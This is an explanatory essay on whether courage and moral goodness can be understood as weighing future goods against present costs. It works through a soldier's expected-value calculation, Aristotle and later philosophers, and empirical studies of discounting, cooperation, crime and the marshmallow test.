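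### The soldier's sum

The case for seeing courage as a trade of present fear for a later good begins with what cowards lose by giving in to fear. Eamonn Callan says in *Patience and Courage* that we cannot expect a coward to pursue even his own good when he thinks it hazardous. Such a man might put off an operation or never ask for a promotion, letting a few minutes of fright outweigh something worth far more to him.

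Now suppose a soldier has to decide whether to stand firm or run. Standing costs him 10 in fear now. He has a 0.9 chance of surviving, and if he survives he gains 40, in safety and in the respect of his town. The rest of his life is worth F to him if he lives and nothing if he dies. If he runs, he certainly lives but gains nothing. Treating everything after today as one later period, the two options are worth

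standing: −10 + δ × 0.9 × (40 + F)

running: δ × F

so standing is better when −10 + δ(36 − 0.1F) is more than 0. The 36 is the gain multiplied by his chance of living to enjoy it, and 0.1F is the share of his remaining life that he stakes.

| Value of the rest of his life (F) | Later value of standing (36 − 0.1F) | Standing is better when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | δ is above 0.28 |
| 100 | 26 | δ is above 0.385 |
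| 200 | 16 | δ is above 0.625 |
| 260 | 10 | never (at δ = 1 the options are equal) |
| 500 | −14 | never |

When F is 100, caring about the future favours courage. A man whose δ is 0.3 runs away, and he makes the kind of mistake the model describes by letting a bad morning outweigh the years after it.

If F is 500, he would be accepting an expected loss of 50 for an expected gain of 36. Running is better by 10 if his δ is 0 and by 24 if it is 1. A higher δ favors running because δ multiplies the values of both the life he might lose and the prize he might win, and the expected loss is now larger than the expected gain.

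This is also why recklessness can look like bravery. Imagine a man who enjoys a fight, so that standing is worth 5 to him today and he feels no fear. With F at 500, he stands if 5 − 14δ is more than 0, that is, if his δ is below about 0.36. He holds the line as firmly as anyone, but only because he hardly cares whether he is alive next year, and he would leave if he came to value his future properly.

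### Losing the greatest goods

In *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle makes the soldier the central case of courage. He reasons that death is the most terrible thing, because it is the end and people think nothing is good or bad for the dead, so the brave person must stand up to it. He chiefly means death in battle, where the danger is noblest. He thinks brave people are fearless about disease too, but he would not call the woman who rings the clinic courageous in the strict sense.

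Aristotle comes close to the idea of a trade when he suggests that the goal of courage may be pleasant but hidden by the circumstances, as it is in boxing. Boxers aim at the crown and the honours, which are pleasant, but the blows hurt so much and the prize is so small that their goal seems to have nothing pleasant about it. Unlike a winning boxer, though, the brave man may not live to enjoy a reward. He faces wounds and death because it is noble to do so, or shameful not to. The better and happier he is, the more the prospect of death pains him, because a life like his is most worth living and "he is knowingly losing the greatest goods".

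In the soldier's sum, this man has the highest F, and Aristotle thinks he is perhaps all the braver for standing with so much to lose. Aristotle says the best professional soldiers may be less brave men who have no other good and sell their lives for small profits. Their F is close to zero, so standing makes sense for any of them whose δ is above 0.28. The people with the best reason to stand in the sum are therefore the ones Aristotle admires less. He also refuses to call people brave if they die to escape poverty, love or pain. Their F is negative, and with F at −100, a δ above 0.22 would be enough to justify standing.

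If a man with an F of 500 and a δ of 1 stands firm, and has judged his chances correctly, acting nobly must be worth at least 24 to him. If he is certain to die, and so cannot win the 40, it must be worth at least 510. If a man with the same F but a δ of 0.1 were certain to die, 60 would be enough. So the more weight someone gives the future, the more nobility has to be worth to him before he will die for it.

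In *Friendship Continued*, Book 9 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that a good person will die for his friends or his country if necessary. He prefers one year of noble life to many ordinary years, and one great action to many trivial ones, so he chooses "a great prize" for himself. The practised weigher in Plato's *Protagoras* could make this comparison of totals. But the good person gets his prize in the act itself, and the years he gives up would have come afterwards. The timing is the same when a drinker prefers one splendid evening to years of good health. The two choices differ in what each man gets, so the virtue cannot consist in preferring the later good.

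### Goods the soldier will not live to see

A defender of the model can count goods that go to other people or that come after the soldier's death. Suppose he is certain to die if he stands, losing an F of 500, but his death makes the town's future better by 600. If he gives the town's good the same weight as his own, standing is worth −10 + 600δ and running is worth 500δ. He should then stand if his δ is above 0.1, so regard for the future again favours courage.

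As psychology this is plausible, since soldiers do think about their children. But δ no longer decides much, because the town's good years and his own would be the same years and δ multiplies both. The choice now depends mainly on how much weight he gives other people's good. If he gives it half the weight of his own, the town's 600 shrinks to 300 and he runs at any δ. Psychologists measure this kind of weight separately from patience. *Social discounting of pain* pairs the usual hyperbolic formula for delay with a second function for social distance, in which a stranger's pain counts for less than a friend's.

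A passer-by who pulls a stranger out of a burning car needs courage. But if she burns her hands in the same minute as she saves him, she makes no trade between now and later.

Delay does matter to someone who risks her life for a distant cause. A member of a resistance movement may think her death could help free her country in twenty years. With a δ of 0.9 a year, that freedom counts now for only about an eighth of what it will be worth then. If her δ were much lower, she might care deeply about her compatriots and still decide that freedom was too far off to die for. She is probably the best example of courage as regard for the future, although her courage also depends on caring about people who will outlive her.

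### What else makes people stand firm

Aristotle describes five states that people mistake for courage. Each can be understood as a change to one of the soldier's numbers.

| State | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of disgrace, or hope of honour | Hector, who dreads the reproaches of another Trojan | Running costs more |
| Experience | Professional soldiers, who can tell a real danger from a false alarm | The chance of survival is higher |
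| Anger | Wild beasts that attack when wounded | Fear costs little or nothing |
| Optimism | Men who have won many fights, and drunks | He overestimates his chance of survival |
| Ignorance | Argives who met Spartans and took them for Sicyonians | He does not know that there is much risk |

A man in one of these states may stop standing firm when his estimate of the danger rises again. The Argives fled once they knew whom they were fighting. Professional soldiers are the first to run when they are outnumbered, whereas a force of citizens once stayed and died at a temple of Hermes. Aristotle thinks such citizens come closest to true courage, because they act from shame and a desire for honour.

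Aristotle faults the professional soldiers for standing while the odds were good and leaving when they were bad. A discounting theorist could fairly defend this as sensible weighing. But Aristotle's objection is that they fear death more than disgrace, and correcting their discount factor δ would not change that.

Rash people fit the model better. Aristotle says in *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance* that they wish for danger beforehand but shrink back when it comes, while brave people are quiet beforehand and keen in the moment of action. The rash pattern looks like preference reversal. Suppose the soldier with an F of 100 would receive his gain of 26 three days after the fight, and that he discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1 per day. On the day before the fight, the fear counts for 5 and the gain for 5.2, so he is eager to go. On the day of the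 fight, the fear counts for 10 and the gain for 6.5, so he runs away.

The philosopher David Pears gives a simpler explanation in *Aristotle's Analysis of Courage*, where he takes Aristotle to mean that rash people miscalculate their chances. If so, telling them the true odds the day before would make them less eager. It would not change the eagerness of the soldier who discounts hyperbolically, because he already knows the odds. Aristotle probably thought that most rash people miscalculate, but he also thought that many were cowards pretending to be brave, an explanation that requires neither miscalculation nor discounting.

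Aristotle adds that a sudden danger tests courage better than a foreseen one, which people can face because they have reasoned about it beforehand. In a sudden danger they have to act from character, as the passer-by at the burning car does with no time to weigh the consequences. This is consistent with the descriptive claim, which requires only that brave people act as if they weighed the future properly. But it suggests that the policy has to be in place before the emergency, as a trained disposition.

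### Sticker and Shifter

The soldier's calculation depends on what he wants, and a coward can change what he wants. In *Rational Powers in Action V*, Sergio Tenenbaum imagines two cowards who set off to bring the Holy Grail back to their country and learn that a killer rabbit is in their way. Sticker never gives up on the Grail. He spends the rest of his life taking a few steps towards the rabbit, losing his nerve and going back to his hiding place. Shifter says to herself, "well, who needs this trinket?" and goes home.

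Sticker violates the principle of instrumental reasoning, which requires people to take the necessary means to the ends they pursue. A discounting theorist can describe him fairly well by saying that the Grail matters more to him than the rabbit while he is hiding, but not once he is a few steps closer.

Reason does not forbid Shifter to abandon her ends, even if she drops each one as soon as she sees that it involves danger. If she were the soldier, she would decide that the later gain of 40 was worth 0. Even if she gave the future full weight, with a δ of 1, she should still go home, given her values.

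Tenenbaum thinks Shifter still falls short of ideal rationality. Instrumental rationality, for him, is the capacity to pursue whatever ends one has, and cowardice limits that capacity. Shifter could face the rabbit, whereas nobody can travel faster than light. She gives up because she expects that she won't face it, so the limit lies in her own will. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, compares this to the odd way he holds a pen, which lets him write legibly with most pens but makes him smudge everything with a fountain pen. If he avoids fountain pens, he never writes badly, but he still can't write well with one.

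In *Rational powers and inaction*, Paul (2023) asks why Shifter's habit is a defect if it never makes her fail to take the means to her ends. The natural explanation of the habit is that she has one overriding end, a life without danger, and pursues it very efficiently. Tenenbaum cannot criticise her for that, because he holds that a theory of instrumental rationality should allow people almost any ends. Paul adds that being unable to pursue some ends can be useful, since people are often tempted by bad ones. Tenenbaum discusses someone whose cowardice stops her from robbing a bank. He replies that if he were allergic to ink pots, his trouble with fountain pens might save his life but would still be a limitation.

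The reply works for the bank robber, but it is less effective against the suggestion that Shifter simply cares most about safety. Still, Shifter wanted the Grail until she heard about the rabbit, and nothing she learnt about the rabbit made the Grail less worth having. A sensible person could also turn back after deciding that a cup was not worth her life, and nobody could tell the two apart from a single quest. The difference would show if the rabbit were guarding her child, because the sensible person would go on, while Shifter would presumably talk herself out of wanting to save the child.

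Paul thinks cases like this are a major reason to believe that people are under some rational pressure to keep to earlier decisions. Shifter's fault would then be a kind of irresolution. That explanation would not cover a more cautious Shifter who never sets out because she knows she would not follow through.

### Brave burglars and pointless risks

Tenenbaum treats courage as a virtue of this instrumental kind, so he allows that a daring burglar can be brave. He calls this the Kantian conception of courage and contrasts it with an Aristotelian one, on which people show courage only in pursuing good ends. His only reason for choosing the Kantian conception is that he finds it more intuitive, and he adds that the burglar's acts are still not virtuous. The soldier's sum also fits the Kantian conception, since the 40 in it could equally stand for the value of stolen silver.

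On Pears's interpretation, even Aristotle's courage has room for very different goals. He calls it an executive virtue, and distinguishes three things that a brave person has in view:

- the external goal, which varies from case to case, such as winning a battle or keeping a secret
- the internal goal, which is to act bravely because that is noble
- the counter-goal, such as wounds or death, which the person wants to avoid.

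Temperance differs from courage because, if it serves a further goal, that goal is always something like health or happiness. Pears says a brave person weighs the external goal against the counter-goal, and then considers how likely each outcome is. This is nearly the soldier's calculation, but without the discount factor δ. It also includes the internal goal, which a burglar who wants only the silver would lack.

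Pears invents a virtue called "darage" to show what courage would be like without a varying goal. Someone with darage takes moderate risks, but pointlessly, like a mountaineer or a racing driver. Though he still wants to avoid harm, he has no further goal that makes the danger worth facing.

He also sets aside the courage of people who are dying of an illness, since they have no external goal of this kind. They are a harder case for the discounting theorist than the soldier is. A woman who faces her last weeks steadily gains no later good by it, and may not be helping anyone else. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle calls such people tough or enduring instead of courageous. One could say she has patience, in Aquinas's sense of bearing sorrow well, though most people would call her brave.

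### Acting without fear

Aristotle thinks a brave man's fear should be in proportion to the danger, so that it never really tempts him to run. Someone who feared nothing at all, not even earthquakes or the waves, would in his view be a sort of madman. A temperate person, by contrast, has no bad appetites to overcome. Pears argues that Aristotle could not quite say the same of courage and fear, because courage requires that the brave person wants to stay alive.

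Paytas (2021), in *Be Not Afraid*, defends fearlessness as a higher virtue than courage. Paytas holds that fear includes a motivation to avoid the danger, and that this motivation would not disappear at once if the person judged that she ought to face it. A racing heart is therefore not enough for fear. If two boxers both have sweaty palms before a title fight, but the challenger can hardly wait to get into the ring while the champion thinks about faking an injury, only the champion is afraid.

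Paytas also imagines the former heavyweight champion Lennox Lewis leaving a pub because a larger, younger man wants to fight him. Lewis's heart is racing and he wants to get away. But he isn't afraid either, because he has learnt to ignore troublemakers and would have gone outside without an inner struggle if he had thought he ought to fight.

Paytas most admires someone like a soldier alone in enemy territory who could turn back and claim she had been ambushed, but feels no urge to. She is more reliable than someone who has to overcome her fear each time, and her motives agree with her judgement. Paytas also thinks that being prone to fear reveals a fault in what a person values, because it shows that on some level she puts her own safety first.

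In the soldier's calculation, a fearless person has no present fear to subtract, so she cannot be trading it for a later good. She stands whenever 36 − 0.1F is more than 0, which means F is below 360, whether her δ is 0.2 or 0.9. A reckless man who enjoys a fight has no fear to subtract either. But when F is 500 and nothing else is at stake, he stays, while she judges that the fight is not worth it and walks away, as Lewis did.

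Some philosophers, including Sidgwick and Foot, have found it plausible that overcoming fear is a greater achievement than not feeling it. Paytas answers that a fearless person has probably already overcome fear through years of training, and admits that hardly anyone will get that far. A more serious worry is that Paytas defines fear as something that resists judgement, which makes it almost bad by definition. Paytas replies that people already separate reluctance that follows from judgement from reluctance that resists it, as when they distinguish a conscientious objector from someone who thinks a war is just but hesitates to enlist.

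Aristotle's brave man may be closer to this ideal than he appears. The prospect of losing a good life pains him, but a person can be very sorry to die without feeling any temptation to retreat.

### Liking or disliking risk

A person may also run or stand because of an attitude to risk. Standard decision theory evaluates a gamble using only how much the person values each outcome and how likely each outcome is. Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that the person's attitude to how the possible outcomes are spread matters too, and illustrates this with two people who would both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing.

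In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) represents attitudes to risk with a risk function, which replaces the probability of getting at least a certain benefit with a decision weight. A risk-avoidant person might use the square of the probability, and a risk-inclined person its square root. In her example, a job at a risky start-up has an expected value of 4.01, compared with 4 for a dull but stable job. The risk-avoidant person values the start-up job at 3.10 and takes the stable one. The risk-inclined person values the start-up job at 4.88.

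If the soldier with an F of 100 stands, he has a 0.9 chance of 140 and a 0.1 chance of 0. If he runs, he is sure of 100. A risk-neutral soldier values standing at 126, which is 26 more than running, the same margin as before.

| Attitude to risk | Weight given to a 0.9 chance | Later value of standing, less that of running | Standing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidant | 0.81 | 13.4 | δ is above about 0.75 |
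| Neutral | 0.9 | 26 | δ is above about 0.385 |
| Inclined | 0.95 | 32.8 | δ is above about 0.30 |

A risk-neutral soldier can therefore stand while a risk-averse one runs, even if both have the same δ of 0.6, the same fear and the same hopes. An observer who knew nothing about attitudes to risk would conclude that the soldier who ran cared less about his future.

The second soldier isn't necessarily a coward. Buchak argues that a range of attitudes to risk is rational, and nobody calls Bob cowardly for taking the $50. A gambler isn't brave for preferring long odds, either. A man is a coward if fear makes him refuse a risk that he would accept by his own standards when calm, whether those standards are cautious or bold.

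Hope may link courage and perseverance. Aristotle calls the coward despairing and says that confidence is the mark of a hopeful person. Rioux's *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022) uses Buchak's theory to explain how hope can make it rational to persevere. Hopeful people attend more to the chance that things will go very well, which gives them a risk-inclined pattern of attention. This would help someone through years of research or resistance, but in battle it could also produce Aristotle's optimist, who is confident until things go badly.

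### Getting it over with

If people discounted pains as they discount pleasures, they would always put pains off. With a monthly δ of 0.9, a clinic visit that the woman counts as a loss of 4 today would be a loss of only 3.6 if she went next month. But people often choose to have a pain sooner. In 1987 the economist George Loewenstein asked people how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock, and on average they would pay more to avoid a delayed shock than an immediate one. The usual explanation is dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for something bad.

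Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, tested this with real shocks to the back of the hand. Their 35 participants chose between getting shocks soon and getting them up to 15 minutes later. According to The Conversation's *The science of dread*, 71% chose the sooner shocks, even when that meant getting more of them. Eight people always did, however many extra shocks it brought. Because the delays were short and the pain was mild, the results apply better to waiting for an injection than for a battle.

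In five studies, psychologists also examined choices about rejection, embarrassment and loss. Most participants preferred to postpone losing money or property. Some put off the other unpleasant experiences for as long as possible, while many wanted to have them at once. How a person handled one such experience predicted how they handled another, but was unrelated to how they waited for rewards. This counts against explaining patience and courage by a single discount factor δ, but not decisively, because participants were choosing when to suffer something, not whether to suffer it for a greater good.

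Dread makes it harder to infer courage from behaviour. Suppose a month of waiting would add 2 units of dread. Going to the clinic next month would then be worse for the woman overall than going today (5.6 against 4), so she rings this morning, even if she gives no thought to the treatment. She acts as promptly as a brave woman would, but she does it to escape the wait. A soldier who cannot bear the hours before an attack may likewise charge before the signal.

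## Are people who discount the future less also better people?

People who discount the future less behave slightly better on average. They cooperate a little more in experimental games and are convicted of fewer thefts. But the differences are small, they shrink when researchers control for ability and schooling, and some of the extra cooperation serves the cooperators' own interests. If good people generally weighed the future much better than bad people, we would expect larger differences.

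### Why patience might produce cooperation

Suppose two farmers each own a machine that the other needs once a month. If both lend, each gains 3. If one borrows without lending, he gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If neither lends, each gains 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each farmer does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both lend than if both refuse. They write T for the temptation to refuse (5), R for the reward of lending to each other (3) and P for the punishment of both refusing (1).

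Farmers who will deal with each other only once have no reason in these payoffs to lend. Now suppose they deal every month without end, and a single refusal stops the lending for good. Always lending brings 3 a month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. Refusing brings 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Lending is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

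and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Monthly δ | Value of always lending | Value of refusing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

So according to the formula, a farmer lends if they are patient enough and refuses otherwise. Patience beyond that threshold makes no difference, so a farmer with a δ of 0.6 lends exactly as often as one with a δ of 0.99.

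The threshold also depends on the circumstances. If refusing brought 21 instead of 5, the farmer would need a δ of 0.9 to resist, and any larger prize would tempt even a farmer that patient. A monthly δ of 0.9 is a yearly δ of only 0.28, so the same man might help a neighbour he met every month but would refuse one he met once a year.

A high δ does not guarantee cooperation either, because it makes cooperation worthwhile only with somebody who will return it. A patient farmer whose neighbour never lends should not lend. Cooperation may also harm other people. Two firms that secretly agree to keep prices high are in the same position as the farmers, and the more patient their directors are, the longer they can keep overcharging their customers.

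### Wrongs that never come back

The farmer's reason to behave well is that he loses something later if he doesn't, and that reason disappears when nobody finds out. Suppose he can secretly drain diesel worth 2 to him from his neighbour's machine. If the neighbour discovers it, the lending stops and he loses 2 in every later month. At a δ of 0.9 that loss is worth 18 today, so by this reasoning he should steal whenever the chance of discovery is below one in nine.

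It also disappears at a last meeting. A farmer who is selling up and moving abroad next week has no later months of lending to protect. If both men know in advance which month will be the last, both will refuse in that month whatever happens. Neither then has anything to gain by lending in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

Some people can't retaliate at all. The farmer may look after the bank account of an aunt with dementia, or live upstream of a village whose children will drink the water in fifty years. Even with a δ of 1, he has no reason of this kind to treat them decently. A just person would still do so, which is why Foot's tight corners were such a problem for attempts to show that justice benefits the just person.

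The economist Robert Frank replied to these cases in 1988 by arguing that honest feelings work as commitments. A cook and a manager could do very well by opening a restaurant together, but the cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could fiddle the books, each without the other finding out. Two people who behave well only when it benefits them will not take that risk, but two who would feel terrible about cheating can, provided each can tell that the other feels this way. Frank thought people often can, because sincere feelings show in the face and voice and are hard to fake. In a later experiment by Frank and two colleagues, strangers talked for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma in private, and they predicted each other's choices better than chance.

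Frank also connected this with discounting, since guilt hurts immediately while a ruined reputation hurts later. Suppose a farmer with a δ of 0.4 gains 2 now by refusing to lend and loses 2 in each later month. Those losses are worth only 1.33 today, so he refuses. If refusing also makes him feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 1, his immediate gain falls to 1, and he lends. If the guilt is equivalent to a loss of 2 or more, he lends whatever his δ is, even if nobody would know he had refused and he is emigrating within the week.

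This is a good argument for the justifying claim because it gives a reason to have an honest disposition even though some honest acts are not worth doing. It gives less support to explaining honesty by the discount factor, δ. In a population with working consciences, impatient people would behave nearly as well as patient ones, and δ would matter mainly among people who feel little guilt. The argument also depends on other people's ability to spot a fraud, so it gives no reason for honesty to someone who has already fooled everyone.

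### Patience in cooperative games

In *Patience is a virtue*, Curry, Price and Price (2008) reasoned that returning favours means giving up something now for a larger benefit later, so patient people should be readier to do it. They tested this with a public-good game. In such games, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by keeping their own money and taking a share of everyone else's. People with lower discount rates contributed more.

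However, a public-good game usually pays everybody on the same day, so a patient player's δ gives him no direct reason to contribute. Perhaps he has learned to cooperate from a lifetime of dealing with people he meets again, and brings that habit into the laboratory. Or patient people may contribute more because they are cleverer or better off.

Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026) distinguished kindness from investment more carefully in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*. Their 297 British participants completed three tests of patience and played three games in which the other player might repay them.

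- In the trust game, a player can send money to a stranger. The amount grows on the way, and the stranger may send some back. The researchers subtracted what the player gave in a version where nothing could come back.
- In the helping game, a player can help another at some risk to himself. Here they subtracted the help he gave to someone who would have no chance to return it.
- In the centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop. Continuing makes later payoffs larger, but a player whose partner stops gets less than if he had stopped first.

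| Test of patience | Trust game | Helping game | Centipede game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 choices between money now and more money later | Patient people invested more | No clear link | No clear link |
| Waiting while coins arrive, one a minute | No clear link | Patient people helped more (borderline) | Patient people continued longer, among those who neither always nor never cooperated |
| Sending a boat to a nearer or a farther island | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

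Only three of the nine pairings showed a link, and all three links were weak. Someone one standard deviation more patient than average (more patient than about five people in six) invested about 0.14 standard deviations more in the trust game. Together, the measures of patience, planning and attitude to risk accounted for about 10% of the differences between people in the helping game and 5% in the trust game.

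Because of the subtractions, the scores in the trust and helping games leave out ordinary generosity and show only how much more a person gives when the recipient can give something back. Patient people seem to be slightly better at investing in other people, which is what the repeated prisoner's dilemma predicts and is the concern in Frank's example of the cook. Better planners helped less in the helping game. Keupp and colleagues suggest that, like the farmers in their last month, they may have foreseen that their partners would have no further reason to repay them.

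Lu, Liang and Hong (2023), in *Time Matters*, found that people gave less to others as the delay grew, roughly along the hyperbolic curve, and that impulsive, present-minded people cut their giving more steeply. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, a review of such experiments, reports less uniform results. Trust survives short delays surprisingly well, and decisions about helping others do not show the inconsistency over time usually found in decisions about one's own rewards. People may well weigh the future differently when the money is for somebody else.

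The links are even weaker outside the laboratory. *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?* (Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) combined 299 results from 39 papers on how people treat the environment. If patience makes people better citizens anywhere, it should do so here, because the sacrifices come early, the benefits come late, and most of the benefits go to others. The paper found little evidence that preferences measured in a laboratory strongly predict behaviour, and the link was significant only when researchers had measured the preferences in the field. Time preferences did predict donations of money to environmental causes, as did attitudes to risk and to other people.

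### Discounting and crime

Crime is better suited than games to large studies because the state keeps records of it. Most theft also fits the discounting model well, since the thief gets the money immediately and any punishment comes months later.

*Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014), the working paper version of an article published in 2016 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses a survey that nearly all the 13-year-olds in Stockholm county took on one school day in 1966. One question was whether they would choose 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years (about $140 or $1,400 in modern money). A child would need a yearly δ below about 0.63 to prefer the smaller sum. The researchers then looked up the convictions that 6,749 of the boys received between the ages of 15 and 31. The table compares each group with the boys who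 were certain they wanted the money now, after adjustment for intelligence and for the parents' income and education.

| Answer at 13 | Any crime | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 900 now | −10.4 points | −7.8 | −3.5 |
| Cannot choose | −7.2 | −5.8 | −3.4 |
| Probably 9,000 later | −9.4 | −6.7 | −3.3 |
| Certainly 9,000 later | −9.3 | −6.7 | −2.1 |
| *Share of all the men with a conviction* | *29.1%* | *14.5%* | *6.6%* |

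Åkerlund and colleagues describe the boys who were certain to wait as 32% less likely to have a conviction than the most impatient boys. They divided the difference between the two groups, 9.3 percentage points, by the average conviction rate of 29.1%. The most impatient boys must have had a rate well above the average, perhaps 38%, so compared with them the reduction is nearer a quarter. The effect was about a third as large as that of intelligence.

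Oddly, only the small group of boys who were certain they would take the 900 stand out in the table. A boy who would *probably* take it discounts very steeply, if his answer means anything, yet he was no more likely to end up in court than a boy who was certain to wait. Åkerlund and colleagues suggest that discounting matters for crime only when it is extreme, and a threshold like the farmers' could produce that result. Alternatively, answering "certainly" at 13 may reflect something besides a discount rate, such as haste or not taking the survey seriously.

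Among men who had offended at all, impatience was much less closely related to the number of offences. Allowing for years of schooling cut the main effect by about 40%, which suggests that impatient boys got into trouble partly because they left school earlier.

The Danish study *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men* (2022) improved on the Swedish one by paying people according to their choices. Epper, Fehr and colleagues invited a random sample of 18- and 19-year-olds to take part online, and linked the answers of 2,254 men to police records. In a typical question, a man could take 250 kroner after eight weeks, or leave some of it until week sixteen and earn 2.4% interest. Courts had convicted 13.4% of the men of a non-traffic offence committed between the ages of 15 and 20.

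The most impatient man was 8.9 percentage points more likely to have a conviction than the most patient. With all the controls, including school grades, the parents' records and a question about self-control, the gap was 5.0 points. Liking risk mattered more (7.9 points with the same controls). Altruism, measured by how much money each man gave away, predicted fewer convictions, but the link faded after controlling for grades.

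Some of these offences came before the experiment, and in those cases a conviction may have made a man impatient, by changing his outlook or finances, rather than the reverse. The effect of impatience on offences at 19 and 20 alone, with all the controls, was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Epper and colleagues also found that impatience and love of risk predicted property crime, while poor self-control predicted violent, drug and sexual offences. A man can make sensible choices between present and future money in a study and still assault someone. He resembles Aristotle's angry man, who rushes off before hearing all his instructions, more than he resembles an economist's model of someone who discounts the future.

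Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of adults with convictions in *Value preference in forensic population*. Nine compared offenders with other people, and in seven of those the offenders discounted more steeply. In one from New Zealand, people in the community valued $2,520 in a year the same as $1,000 now, while offenders wanted $8,183. The yearly discount factors (δ) are 0.40 and 0.12. In a Chinese study from the review, *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 518 offenders discounted more steeply than 636 other people, but the offenders also felt more deprived than the people around them.

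Comparisons like these don't show whether impatience leads to crime or a criminal record makes people impatient. In one British study, released prisoners discounted more steeply than people without convictions, but men still in prison did not, which looks more like an effect of circumstances than of character. Only two of the 25 studies followed people over time. One, of 411 London men, found that discounting, measured by a few questions about money, weakly predicted the number of later convictions, even after allowing for IQ and family income. The other followed Dutch parolees with drug problems for about fourteen months and found no such link.

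Some of the worst people in these studies discount the future fairly little. British prisoners who had used weapons had the lowest discount rates of the three groups in their study, though the study was small and the difference could be due to chance. In an American prison, men with psychopathy and little anxiety chose the smaller immediate reward less often than other prisoners with little anxiety, although Sebalo and colleagues rate that study as poor. They also cite work on people without convictions, in which those with sadistic or aggressive traits were more willing to wait if waiting let them do more harm. A high δ makes such people, Gregory the Great's patient avengers, more dangerous.

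### Waiting for marshmallows

Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments with children became famous for their follow-up results. Ten years later, parents rated the children who had waited as more competent at school and with other people, and as better at planning and handling frustration, according to *I want to media multitask and I want to do it now*. The children all came from the Stanford University community, as the World Economic Forum's *Why the famous 'Marshmallow test' may be wrong* (2018) points out.

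In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018), Watts, Duncan and Quan repeated the analysis with a more varied group of 918 children, concentrating on those whose mothers had not finished college. Each extra minute that a child waited at age four was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at fifteen. This link was half as strong as the one Mischel found, and it shrank by two thirds when they controlled for the child's family, home and early abilities. The Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings* reports that waiting did not predict later behaviour or personality.

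Researchers have argued about the controls. These include tests of thinking at two and three and a measure of the baby's temperament, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Marshmallow Test Fail to Replicate?* If self-control at four develops from early thinking skills and temperament, controlling for them removes part of what the marshmallow test measures. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* analysed data on the same children the way Mischel would have, using a method announced in advance, and found that waiting predicted three of five later outcomes. The researchers disagree mostly about which question to ask. Whether a child waits at four does help predict the child's prospects, but teaching the child to wait, and changing nothing else, would probably make little difference to them.

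By adulthood even the simple links have almost gone. Sperber, Vandell and colleagues (2024), in *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes*, followed 702 children from the same project to the age of 26. Those who had waited longer had slightly more education and slightly lower body mass, but the correlations were only 0.17 in size, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between people. After the controls, Sperber and colleagues found almost nothing. Mischel also helped to follow the children he had originally tested into their forties. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers*, the time they had waited predicted none of about a dozen outcomes, including wealth, smoking, procrastination and visits to the dentist.

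Most of these measures concern how well the person's own life has gone, and very few concern how the person treats others. Even a strong correlation with education and wealth would not have shown whether the patient children grew up to be honest or kind.

The test may not measure discounting very well either. Mischel's children did not know when the adult would come back, and the psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argue that giving up can then be rational. They start from the puzzle of why some children wait for a while and then eat the marshmallow. If a child knew that the second one was coming in fifteen minutes, its value to her would rise every minute, whether she discounted exponentially or hyperbolically. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it would be even more worthwhile later, so discounting predicts that children will either eat at once or wait until the end.

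Uncertainty about the wait removes the puzzle. Suppose a girl thinks it equally likely that the adult will be back in five minutes or in an hour. The second marshmallow is worth 10 to her, and she loses 0.5 for each minute she waits. Waiting five minutes is a good bet, because she expects to gain 5 and loses only 2.5. If nobody has come by then, she knows that she has another 55 minutes to wait and would lose 27.5, so she sensibly eats the marshmallow. She doesn't discount the future at all and never changes her mind about what she wants, but an observer would still conclude that she gave in to temptation.

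Trust matters for the same reason. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, three- and four-year-olds waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900. Other children waited 535 seconds after an adult had failed to keep commitments, and only 394 when the failure had turned out well. In *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, people were less willing to wait for a reward from a stranger whose description or face made them seem untrustworthy. So some of what looks like self-control in a child may reflect the character of the adults around her.

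### Is there one discount rate per person?

The discount factor can stand for a virtue only if it is reasonably stable over time and applies to more than money.

*The Vivid Present* (Parthasarathi, McConnell and colleagues, 2017) describes discount rates as differing widely between people but remarkably steady within one person. *Mental health and socio-cognitive predictors of adherence to COVID-19 social distancing rules* reports that 287 English adolescents answered the same 27 money questions twice during the pandemic, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.68. The share of an imaginary £5 that they would give to charity correlated at only 0.47. This suggests that impatience is a more stable trait than generosity in teenagers, at least as far as these short tests can measure either.

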